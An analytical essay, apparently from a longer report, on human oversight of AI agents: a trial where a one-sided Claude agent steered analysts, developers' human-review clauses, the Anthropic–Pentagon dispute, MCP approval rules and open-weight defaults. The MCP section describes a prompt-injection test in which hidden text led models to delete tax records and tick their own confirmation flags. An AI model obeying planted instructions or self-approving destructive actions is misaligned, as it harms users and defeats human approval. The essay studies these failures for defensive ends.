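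The 15% is less damning than it looks, because people asked to justify a choice normally give their reasons without saying where they heard them. An analyst who writes that yield per hectare ignores costs has answered the question properly, even if Claude supplied the point. But an employer reading the finished analysis, like the researchers, can't tell from the text whether the analyst borrowed the argument or came up with it independently.

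The usage studies would probably miss this influence too, because they would count an hour spent discussing methods with Claude as augmentation.

### The weaker result on the recommendation

The side the agent favored had a much smaller effect on analysts' final recommendations, 17 points (p = 0.069). If the agent's preference made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time, above the usual cut-off of 5%. This test was also less sensitive than the main one, because each analyst made four analytical decisions but only one recommendation. The trial found some sign that analysts would recommend what the agent favored even when it contradicted their own estimate, an effect of 23 points, but that could easily be chance too (p = 0.110).

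The analysts may not have kept control of the final decision, because each of the four earlier choices could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points and the board's threshold was only 3% to 4%. An agent that has successfully argued for a measure and a method may not need to argue about the conclusion. In a further analysis, the four earlier coin flips alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory, so it needs repeating with new analysts before anyone relies on the exact figure.

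The trial has other limits. The sample was small, with 50 people, who all did the same fictional task with no career or client at stake. They knew the statistical methods but not farming, and almost a third had two years' experience or less. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing the results. Almost any reasonable analysis would find a 72-point effect, so the late registration casts little doubt on it, but it is one more reason for caution about the 17-point figure.

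The trial's most important limitation is that the agent was instructed to take a side. An ordinary agent might list both options without recommending either, and would presumably influence people less. The trial therefore shows how much a one-sided agent can influence people, but not how much Claude does in everyday work.

This result helps Anthropic less than most of its research does, because it suggests that customers supervise Claude badly. But it fits Anthropic's argument that human approval is a poor safeguard, which the company used to justify auto mode.

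### One model advising many firms

A popular model with a bias affects thousands of firms at once, while a person with the same bias affects only the firms they work for. When the researchers ran the agent without assigning it a side, it picked the same combination of five options in 91% of runs. Such a model would give nearly every cooperative the same analysis, even though fifteen other combinations of the first four choices are just as defensible.

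A short calculation shows how much this could matter. Let *f* be the share of analysts who follow the agent on any one decision. If two firms use the same agent and it always favours the same option, their analysts agree on that decision with probability

*f*² + (1 − *f*)²

because either both follow the agent or both reject it. Raising this to the fourth power gives the chance that they agree on all four analytical decisions, assuming that analysts make each decision independently.

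| Share who follow the agent | Two firms agree on one decision | Two firms agree on all four |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no influence) | 50% | 6% |
| 70% | 58% | 11% |
| 86% (as in the trial) | 76% | 33% |

At the trial's rate, two firms would produce identical analyses about five times as often as by chance. The figure in the top row is lower than it would be in practice, since analysts who studied the same textbooks would agree fairly often without AI. The 70% row is a guess at what a less insistent agent might achieve, and even that would nearly double the chance of a match.

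People can easily mistake this kind of agreement for confirmation. A board that doubts a consultant's report may pay for a second opinion and feel reassured when the two match. But if both consultants used the same model, the second report adds much less evidence than an independent one would. The same is true when an insurer's claims department and outside auditor use the same supplier's agent. Using models from different companies should help, but only if their preferences differ. The trial tested only Claude, so it doesn't show whether they do.

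Clearer instructions can reduce a model's influence. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) examined how GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, analysed the effect of an exposure on disease. Its conclusions depended on whether the researchers presented the exposure as something the model already expected to be harmful, with a gap of 88 percentage points between the two versions. When the researchers told the model to estimate the total causal effect, the gap fell to 72 points. It fell to 54 when they also told it which variables had been measured after the exposure, since adjusting for those can hide part of the effect.

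So a user who knows exactly what to ask for leaves less to the agent's judgement, but a 54-point gap is still very large. The method is also hardest for the people who need it most, because specifying the right quantity and warning the agent about the wrong variables is already a good part of the expert's job.

Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest changing the agent instead, so that it gives the best argument for each option or asks for the user's view before offering its own. Turner thinks analysts can get some of this today by adding it to the standing instructions a coding agent reads when it starts work. Few people are likely to do so, judging by how many keep whatever default they get. A developer could make this behavior the default for everyone, but users would have more to read and more questions to answer, and those who approve permission prompts without reading them may start to skip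 the balanced arguments too. Anthropic could test this by rerunning the trial with an agent that argues both sides and measuring how far the 86% falls.

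## Usage policies that require a human reviewer, and the Pentagon dispute

Because people readily adopt a model's judgement, a developer may try to protect those affected by requiring its customers, by contract, to have a human check the result. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have such a clause for decisions that could leave someone without a job, a loan or medical treatment. Most customers accept the terms as written. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, refused two of Anthropic's other restrictions and then moved to bar the company from military work.

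### Five decisions under three policies

Anthropic's current policy names eleven "High-risk Areas": law, medicine, finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education, access to healthcare, public benefits, and legal status, which includes asylum and court-like decisions. It requires human review and disclosure of AI use in all of them, for advice as well as decisions. The disclosure needn't name Claude. A qualified reviewer has the training or experience to judge the output in that field, plus a licence if the law requires one for the work, and remains responsible for the result.

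OpenAI requires human review of high-stakes actions in a similar list of areas, which also includes critical infrastructure, migration and the safety components of products. It doesn't define who counts as a reviewer or require customers to tell the affected person about the AI. Under a separate clause, a licensed professional must have "appropriate involvement" when tools give other people tailored advice that requires a licence.

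Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* requires a human to supervise automated decisions that materially harm a person's rights in sensitive fields, such as employment, healthcare, finance and insurance. Supervision is a looser requirement than review, because a manager who watches a chart of weekly rejection rates could claim to supervise a hiring system without reading any applications.

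On a plain reading, the three policies treat five ordinary uses like this.

| Use | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| A health app tells a patient to halve a dose | Qualified reviewer and disclosure | Licensed professional | Supervision, if the advice counts as a decision |
| A start-up's tool writes a tenant's reply to an eviction notice | Qualified reviewer and disclosure | Licensed professional, if the work requires a licence | Supervision, if the reply counts as a decision |
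| An insurer cuts a claim from $2,000 to $1,600 | Qualified reviewer and disclosure | Human review | Human supervision |
| A bank approves a loan in full | Qualified reviewer and disclosure | Human review | No requirement in this clause |
| An employer rejects an applicant | Qualified reviewer and disclosure | Human review | Human supervision |

Anthropic waives its requirement for human review when a decision is wholly in the individual's favour and concerns insurance claims, approval of care that a clinician has ordered, healthcare services or public benefits. The waiver does not cover loans, jobs, tenancies or university places. A plausible reason is that a loan can ruin the borrower, and hiring one applicant usually means rejecting the others.

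Anthropic also exempts internal drafting, research, summaries and analysis, provided the output isn't the final recommendation. A recruiter who has Claude rank 300 applicants must review the ranking and tell the applicants about it. If she asks Claude for a paragraph on each CV and ranks the applicants herself, the policy probably requires neither step. This exemption looks like the weakest part of the policy. In Anthropic's trial with data analysts, the agent had most influence on the choices that came before the recommendation, and those choices largely predicted the recommendation. A summary that omits an applicant's best job can lead to rejection, just as a low score can.

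When Claude controls machinery that could injure someone, such as a forklift or an infusion pump, the policy requires that a qualified person be able to watch the equipment and stop it, and that something other than the model enforce limits on things like speed or dose. Nobody has to approve each movement, since a forklift would be hard to run that way. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the policy requires a human observer for the forklift but an approver for the loan.

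Anthropic's standard terms ban customers from using Claude to make or suggest decisions about whom to investigate, arrest, charge or sentence, even if a human reviews the output. OpenAI allows law enforcement uses that it has reviewed and approved.

### How the clauses have changed since 2025

In its 2025 *Usage policy update*, Anthropic said its human-review and disclosure rules applied only when the model's output was consumer-facing, not to dealings between businesses. Under the current policy, the test is whether the model is advising or deciding about a specific individual. The change matters for hiring because a ranking that only the recruiter sees isn't obviously consumer-facing, so an employer could have argued in 2025 that the rules didn't apply. The current policy explicitly lists screening and ranking candidates.

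Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications. That understates this change, at least for an employer that had relied on the old limit. The policy became looser elsewhere. Rijo's *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (2026) reports that the old version had seven broad high-risk categories, including one for automatically generated content for publication. A news site had to have a person review such articles and had to disclose the use of AI. The new list of high-risk categories omits these articles.

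OpenAI narrowed its clause on professional advice. Its autumn 2025 wording prohibited the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without a professional, which could have applied to a tenant asking ChatGPT about her own lease. Since 20 November 2026, the ban has applied to people who build or offer tools that advise others, such as a start-up selling lease advice, and no longer covers the tenant. OpenAI also added law enforcement to the purposes that need its approval. Google's clause is worded the same as in a copy of the policy stored in November 2025.

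The advice clause probably did little to change what people asked ChatGPT. The law firm Baker Donelson, in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, told clients that the tools would keep answering legal and medical questions and that the revisions were essentially an attempt to limit liability. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as using their terms to shift the burden to users.

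A clause requiring human review can also protect the developer. If an insurer skips the review and wrongly refuses a claim, the developer can point to the clause the insurer broke. A strict clause therefore has some value to the developer even if no customer obeys it, which is a reason to look at enforcement before giving developers much credit for the wording.

### What a developer can see

OpenAI's published list of policy changes shows that until October 2022, companies building on its models needed approval before launching a product. OpenAI then let them launch once they had submitted an application, and that November it stopped requiring them to register, relying instead on automated and manual monitoring. The approval process gave OpenAI a chance to ask at what stage a person would review the model's work, but it would be very slow with the number of products that now run on these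 models.

Today, a developer can mainly monitor the traffic through its own servers, as far as its privacy terms allow. If a customer sends 300 CVs and asks for a score out of ten for each, the purpose is clear, but the developer can't tell whether anyone read the scores, whether that person knew anything about hiring, or whether the rejection letters mentioned AI (unless the model wrote the letters too). It also can't see how quickly reviewers work, such as when a claims clerk approves 400 recommendations in four hours, an average of 36 seconds on each.

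Companies tend to publicise enforcement against misuse that is visible from outside or in the text itself. Anthropic's October announcement describes state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms that used Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. The Washington Post reported that in January 2024 OpenAI suspended the developer of a chatbot that imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips, because OpenAI's rules prohibited political campaigning and impersonation. The chatbot was on a public website, so anyone could find it. In these cases, neither company had to work out whether a qualified person had meaningfully reviewed a decision.

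Anthropic can now act more easily on incomplete evidence. Rijo notes that its new policy threatens sanctions "if we suspect" a violation, rather than "if we learn" of one, as in the 2025 policy. The new policy also adds warnings and limits on use as milder penalties. A lower threshold makes sense for a company that can see only half of a customer's workflow, but it raises the risk of penalizing honest customers by mistake.

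A better contract could require deployers to record how long each review took and how often the reviewer changed the result, and to provide a sample of these records on request. A low rate of changes wouldn't prove negligence, just as a 97% approval rate in Claude Code doesn't prove fatigue, but it would be harder to justify a reviewer spending only 36 seconds on a disputed medical claim.

### Two restrictions the Pentagon refused

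Anthropic had even less insight into military use. The fullest account is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The order treats most of the following facts as undisputed, although many come from Anthropic's own witnesses.

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, under a looser policy that permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. The policy still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the model could pick a target and launch a strike by itself. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these prohibitions and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. The Pentagon had accepted this arrangement,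 giving the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill without supervision. He also argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law wasn't written to address.

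Anthropic wasn't satisfied with "all lawful uses" because the law may not cover what AI has made possible. For example, an agency might lawfully obtain each of a million records, such as shop receipts and photographs of number plates. There may be no law against using a model to combine them into a day-by-day account of one person's year, because until recently nobody could have done this for a whole population.

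Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that many other vendors had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He said that if Anthropic did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or the Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

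Anthropic refused on the 26th. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, including non-military business. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March and soon afterwards ordered its products out of Pentagon systems within 180 days. That label typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

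### A buyer's doubts and a seller's limits

The government has a serious argument that doesn't assume bad intent by Anthropic. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a secretary of war, but neither can dismiss the head of a software company. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the appeal. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes the practical half of the argument, that a vendor that can withhold, alter or attach conditions to a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage.

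The Pentagon also cited an actual incident. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the appeals opinion, an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports in the record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that this raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Even so, an officer planning a raid would want to know beforehand whether the supplier approves.

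Anthropic argues that it described its product's limits openly and let the buyer decide. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic said it had no back door or remote switch to disable Claude, and the government eventually backed away from the claim that it had one. The government also conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Within one week, Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security and also as a danger to it.

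The two arguments are mostly about different questions. The government's argument is a very good reason for the Pentagon not to buy Claude, and Anthropic never disputed that the Pentagon could decline to buy it. The argument also somewhat supports keeping Claude out of systems that contractors build for the Pentagon, where the same doubts would apply. But Hegseth's original order also forbade an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude to answer customers' emails, which the argument does not support at all.

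### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The California court ruled on 27 August, almost entirely for Anthropic. It held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had denied it a fair hearing beforehand, and had misused the procurement statute behind the first designation. The government's entire rationale for its three actions was in a four-page memorandum written after two of them. The court also noted that the Pentagon went on negotiating with Anthropic immediately after the ban, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage.

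The challenge to the second designation went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, as the law behind the designation requires. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during an active conflict.

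In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The decision depended on how a 2018 law defines a supply chain risk. The definition covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product, or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation, to deny or disrupt its use. The majority held that manipulation requires no bad motive, and that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It also found no retaliation, because in its view the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term and not for its opinions on AI regulation.

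The majority responded to the point that Anthropic had no remote switch by saying that the company shapes Claude's conduct when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old models indefinitely. It added that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The California court had considered one such episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, much less serious. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the refusals once it heard of them.

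The majority's reasoning about training has consequences beyond this contract, because every developer in this market trains its models to refuse some requests. If such training counts as manipulation, the Pentagon could treat any developer as a supply chain risk whenever it dislikes a refusal. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought that neighbouring words in the statute, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", suggested Congress meant covert and hostile acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits on its product. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling creates uncertainty for contractors.

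The rulings can coexist because they concern different statutes. The appeals court had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower one, so one designation fell and the other remains. On 13 October, Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing by the panel or the full appeals court. In the petition, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, and that the Pentagon skipped the notice Congress required.

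The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. These reversals give the prediction some support, but full-court rehearings are rare, and the odds also depend on how many such petitions the court turned down.

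### The suppliers who said yes

Hegseth was right that the Pentagon had alternatives. Axios reported in February that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had agreed to "all lawful use" of its Grok model in classified systems. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the president's order. OpenAI says the contract permits all lawful purposes but bars mass domestic surveillance and bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. The weapons condition relies on rules the Pentagon already had, so it adds less restriction than Anthropic's flat prohibition.

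OpenAI's general usage policy now goes further on paper. Since November, the company has told all national security customers to preserve human judgement over the use of force and referred them to principles that restrict mass domestic surveillance. This is close to what Anthropic had asked for, but it is unclear whether OpenAI would insist on it in a dispute. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and risking designation. Some employees of OpenAI and Google evidently saw this danger, because they filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

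The insurer with the dented-door claim is in a very different position. Changing supplier wouldn't remove the reviewer, because OpenAI's and Google's policies also call for a human when the insurer reduces a claim. The insurer also can't expect Anthropic to rewrite the clause, as Anthropic might for a government customer. If human review is a nuisance, the insurer's easiest option is to accept the terms and quietly ignore them, since Anthropic would probably never find out.

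The Pentagon could also have signed the contract and then broken it, because Anthropic couldn't see what it did with Claude and couldn't have stopped it. Instead, it worked hard to remove two sentences that nobody could enforce by technical means. Most likely it expected its own lawyers and contractors to obey them, or feared more questions like the one about Venezuela. Written terms can evidently influence a large organisation without any monitoring, if someone inside it reads them and worries about a breach. The same may be true of an insurer with a compliance department, but probably not of a ten-person start-up that clicked "accept" to get an API key.

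## The Model Context Protocol and its rules on human approval

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data, such as a calendar, a database or an insurer's payment system. Like usage policies, it has written rules about human approval, but it doesn't come with a contract. Any application that follows the protocol can use any tool that follows it, so programmers don't have to write separate code for each pairing. Thousands of products now rely on the same document, so a sentence in it about human approval could matter a great deal.

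### One payment, from the clerk to the bank

The application the clerk works in is called the host, and it runs the model. Inside the host, a client connects to a server, which is a program that offers an outside service's functions as tools. Suppose the insurer has a server for its payment system, with a tool called send_payment.

1. The client asks the server which tools it has. The server returns each tool's name, a description and the inputs it needs, here a payee and an amount.
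2. The clerk types "Pay the dented-door claim". The host passes her request to the model, along with the list of tools.
3. The model proposes a call to send_payment, with the customer as payee and $1,600 as the amount. No money has moved yet, because the model has only produced text.
4. The host either shows the clerk the proposed payment and waits for her answer, or carries straight on.
5. The client sends the server the tool's name and the two inputs.
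6. The server instructs the bank and returns a result, and the model tells the clerk that the customer has been paid.

The clerk gets to approve the payment only if the host requests her approval before the client sends its message to the server. The server receives the same message whether she studied the payment for two minutes or never saw it.

### What SHOULD and MUST require

The current rules on tool calls are in the *Tools* (2026) section of the Model Context Protocol specification. *Tools* recommends "a human in the loop with the ability to deny tool invocations". It also recommends confirmation prompts and says the host should show users a tool's inputs before sending them, but it prescribes no particular interface.

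All of these rules use the word SHOULD. Capitalised words like this have had fixed meanings in Internet standards since 1997. MUST marks an absolute requirement, while SHOULD allows exceptions where a programmer has a good reason and has understood and weighed the consequences. A host that never asks for human approval can therefore still conform to the protocol.

The Model Context Protocol overview drafted for the 2026 revision looks stricter, because it says "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". But this "must" is in lower case, and the same page says such words are binding only in capitals. It also says the protocol "cannot enforce these security principles". Someone who skims the overview could easily think that consent is compulsory.

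Even a capitalised MUST would have limited force for human approval, because a host that skips the approval prompt gets no error and finishes sooner. Rules about message formats largely enforce themselves, since a client that sends a malformed message gets an error.

### Labels, questions and permissions

Other parts of the specification cover tool labels, a server's questions to the user, its requests to the model, and permission to use the server at all.

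| Subject | What the specification sets | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A tool call | A person SHOULD be able to refuse | Whether the host asks |
| A tool without labels | It counts as possibly destructive | Whether the host asks because of that |
| A server's question to the user | The host MUST offer ways to decline and cancel | Whether the host supports such questions |
| Passwords and payment credentials | The server MUST collect them outside the host, on a web page | When the server asks for them |
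| A server's request to the model | A person SHOULD be able to refuse | Whether the host supports such requests, and whether it asks |
| Permission to use a server | Authorisation is OPTIONAL | Whether the user, an employer or nobody grants it |

The labels are called annotations. One marks a tool as read-only and another marks it as destructive. If the server's author leaves them out, the host should assume that the tool is not read-only and may be destructive. This default is cautious, but it only describes the tool and doesn't oblige the host to do anything about the danger.

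A server's annotations can also be deliberately false, for example marking a tool as read-only when it deletes files. Hosts must therefore treat annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's inventors, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag it can't trust. A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog suggests that a company can rely on annotations from servers its own staff run, but that those from a random server on the internet are "informational at best". In practice, most applications trust any server the user has installed. The closest thing to a widely used safety setting of this kind is GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users have turned on.

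Elicitation, the specification's term for questions to the user, lets a server ask for confirmation itself. The payment server could send "Pay $1,600 to this customer?" for the host to display. The rules for such questions have become stricter. In June 2025 Anthropic only recommended that hosts offer clear ways to decline and cancel, whereas Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) requires it. Since July 2026 a server may ask questions only while it is handling a request from the client, so the clerk never gets an unprompted one.

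The same page lets server authors preselect answers, and recommends that hosts that support this fill them in. An author could therefore show the clerk a form with "yes" already ticked. The research on defaults suggests that this would affect her answer, particularly if she has forty forms to get through.

Sampling lets a server send requests to the host's model, such as a request to summarise a bank statement, and it comes with a human approval step. The maintainers deprecated it in July 2026, so it still works but new software shouldn't adopt it. The Model Context Protocol proposal to deprecate sampling lists human approval among the complications that had kept most applications from supporting it. Servers should now call an AI company's API directly, which removes the host's approval step and with it a chance for the user to refuse. The proposal argues that the change improves security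 overall, because sampling gave attackers a way to reach the host's model.

Authorisation, where it is used, limits the agent more firmly. It relies on OAuth, the system many apps use to request access to data such as your calendar. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), if a user has granted permission only to read files, for example, the server should reject a call that needs permission to change them. The application can then request more access. This limit applies even if the host never prompts the user to approve individual actions.

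However, it is a coarse limit. A clerk who grants an agent access to the payment system on Monday has also authorized the payments it makes on Friday. A post from the Agentic AI Foundation points out that OAuth records consent only once, and the agent may act hundreds of calls later in ways the person never pictured. The clerk may not even see a consent screen, since Descope, which sells login software, reports that an official extension lets an employer grant access centrally.

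### Who can change the text

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025, Google announced support in April, and Microsoft built it into several products that spring. In December 2025 Anthropic transferred the project to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body under the Linux Foundation.

Anyone can now submit a Specification Enhancement Proposal. The Core Maintainers meet every two weeks to discuss and vote on proposals. Two Lead Maintainers can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the other Core Maintainers. Only the Lead Maintainers can propose changes to these governance rules. Two thirds of the Core Maintainers must approve any such change, and so must LF Projects, a Linux Foundation company.

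*MCP in 2026* (2026), an article on a personal website, concludes that Anthropic can no longer change the specification on its own. This is correct about the company's formal powers. Seats belong to individuals, which the Model Context Protocol governance proposal says is meant to prevent capture by any single organisation. But the two Lead Maintainers, who can block any change, both have close ties to Anthropic. David Soria Parra co-invented the protocol there, and Den Delimarsky was working there when he took the role in April 2026.

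Several checks make it harder to steer the protocol in Anthropic's favour. The Core Maintainers include people from OpenAI and Amazon Web Services, the maintainers have to record their decisions openly, and the licence lets anyone copy the specification and develop a rival version. Competitors would have good reason to develop one if a version openly favoured Anthropic.

The July 2026 revision was the largest since launch, but it mostly dealt with running servers at scale and left the sentence on denying tool calls as a recommendation. Making it a requirement would now take more than a vote, because a proposal to change the standard can't become final until the project's test suite includes a matching test, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement. Testing whether a person saw a dialog box is much harder than testing whether a client sends a correctly formatted message,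 since the program at the other end of the connection has no access to the screen.

### What applications and servers do

Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, examined 1,723 applications whose code is on GitHub, using a language model to classify most of them. Only 37.2% had a step that blocks a tool call until the user approves it, while 77.2% let users switch servers or tools on and off. Some form of log was kept by 90.8%, which can help a user find out who received a wrong payment but doesn't stop it. For example, NextChat passes the model's request straight to the tool and records it, while ChatMCP shows a dialog that the user has to answer before anything runs.

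That study counted applications that contain an approval step. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked at which hosts use one by default. They traced the code of 41 popular open-source hosts, of which 25 were finished applications and 16 were toolkits for building agents. By default, 32 of the 41, including all 16 toolkits, had no approval step for an ordinary tool call.

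From a sample of 1,000 code repositories in the official registry, Yao and colleagues estimate that 90% of servers' destructive tools have no confirmation step of their own (with a margin of error from 82% to 95%). They also found 168 tools that ask the user by default before doing something destructive. If the host can't relay the question, 130 of these can still run without a human answer. Some go ahead anyway, and others accept a "confirmed" flag that the model can set.

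Server developers and toolkit makers each seem to be counting on someone else to handle human approval. The developer of one mapping server turned off its confirmation step by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves", while toolkit makers leave approval to whoever builds the application.

The researchers then paired a sample of destructive tools with the 25 applications and calculated what different defaults would do.

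| Default | Destructive calls with no enforced approval | Destructive calls the server refuses | Harmless calls that prompt the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every application relays servers' questions | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every application asks unless the labels mark a tool as safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses without confirmation | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

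These are shares of pairings between applications and tools, not of calls people make. An obscure chat program counts as much as a popular one, so the 60.7% probably overstates what a typical user encounters. In support of this, the share fell to 47.5% when Yao and colleagues added seven closed-source products, including Claude Code, Claude Desktop and Cursor. That is almost exactly the share expected if none of the seven let a destructive call through without some check, although the check may be a classifier rather than a person, as in Claude Code's auto mode. The researchers took these products' behaviour from their documentation and didn't trace the code.

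The 5.4% figure is also too low because it omits destructive tools that the researchers' automatic search missed. Including them raises the figure to at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts. Even so, changing the host's default has a far larger effect than getting hosts to relay servers' questions to users, since most servers never send any. But it also greatly increases the number of prompts about harmless actions, and such prompts led many Claude Code users to turn prompts off.

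Yao and colleagues also tested what an attacker could do through four of the toolkits. They asked an agent to delete one old note, but hid text in the list of notes telling it to delete some tax records too. Four of five inexpensive models deleted the records in 479 of 960 runs, while the fifth never did. When the server required a confirmation flag, the models often set it themselves, even when the hidden text didn't mention the flag. More capable models may resist better, as Claude did in the tests that Anthropic commissioned. But a model that has been fooled can confirm its own mistake, so a flag the model can set doesn't replace asking a person.

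### Signed permission to pay

A protocol can carry proof of a user's approval, as the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) does for payments. Google launched AP2 in September 2025 with more than 60 partners, including Mastercard and PayPal. Its central feature is the mandate, a digital record of what the user has authorised, cryptographically signed so that any later change can be detected.

In the launch design, a shopper who is present signs a mandate for the exact basket and price. A shopper who wants the agent to buy something later signs conditions beforehand, such as a kettle for under $50 before Friday, and the agent can complete the purchase alone once it finds a match. The shop and the payment companies can check the mandate themselves, so they can reject a $90 kettle even if the host never asked the shopper about it. With an ordinary MCP call, the payment server would have to trust the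 host.

A signature doesn't prove that anyone read the terms, though. Someone who signs "household goods under $500" has delegated nearly as much as someone who turned off permission prompts, and an attacker could still steer the agent to a bad purchase within the limit. The host also controls the signing screen, so it can suggest a generous limit that many people will accept.

Mandates would be harder to extend to other kinds of action. Shops and banks lose money when a customer disputes a payment, which gives them a reason to demand proof of permission. The operator of a file server has less reason to demand it, because they lose little when an agent deletes the wrong folder.

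### Whether the protocol sets the default

Although many companies use MCP, the evidence mostly supports the common view that the protocol only carries messages and the host application controls when to ask for human approval. OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and Microsoft's VS Code all ask before most tool calls by default, but the same companies' toolkits for building agents ship with approval turned off. Qwen Code, which is based on Gemini CLI, replaced Google's approval prompt with a classifier. If the protocol's wording determined the default, these products would behave much more alike.

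MCP still strongly influences delegation because it makes connecting an agent to a tool much easier. An insurer that can connect an agent to its payment system in an afternoon is more likely to let the agent pay claims than an insurer that needs a six-month software project to connect one.

Another problem with the reply is that the messages don't show whether the user has already approved a call, so a server must either trust the host or ask again. In the scenario where every destructive tool requires its own confirmation, the server refuses a call that the user has just approved in 14.4% of pairings across all 41 hosts. Yao and colleagues suggest letting a host declare that it obtains human approval, so that servers need to refuse only where it doesn't. A host could make a false declaration, but most of the failures they found involve no deception and occur because the software's makers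 expected someone else to ask for approval.

The maintainers could also change the project's official software libraries instead of rewording its rules. Majeed and colleagues found that 81.1% of applications use one of these libraries to communicate with servers. If the libraries blocked destructive calls until the application supplied an approval function, most applications would get the new default when they updated. A programmer could still write a function that approves every call, but would have to do so deliberately.

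## What remains of a developer's defaults after open-weight release

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu all release models this way. Suppose the motor insurer switches from Claude to Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's latest open-weight model, and runs it on its own servers. The clerk types the same instruction about the same dented door. Which of Moonshot's defaults still affect her claim depends on where each one is stored.

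| Default | Where it resides | What happens when the insurer runs the model itself |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts and autonomy settings | The agent software | The insurer chooses the software and its settings |
| Monitoring, warnings and account bans | The developer's servers | They stop, because no traffic reaches the developer |
| Usage policy | The contract with the developer | Only the terms of the model's licence apply |
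| Refusals and other trained habits | The weights | They carry over until somebody trains the model further |
| Skills the developer left out of training | The weights, as a gap | The gap carries over, and filling it takes new data and more training |

Closed products also have safeguards outside the model, such as filters that check requests. American and British government evaluators compared the hacking ability of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, with that of closed American models. According to TechInformed, they turned off these outer safeguards in the closed models, although the public versions have them on. K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits, which use software flaws to break into systems. A company that downloads K3 has no outer safeguards unless it adds them.

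### What stays in the weights

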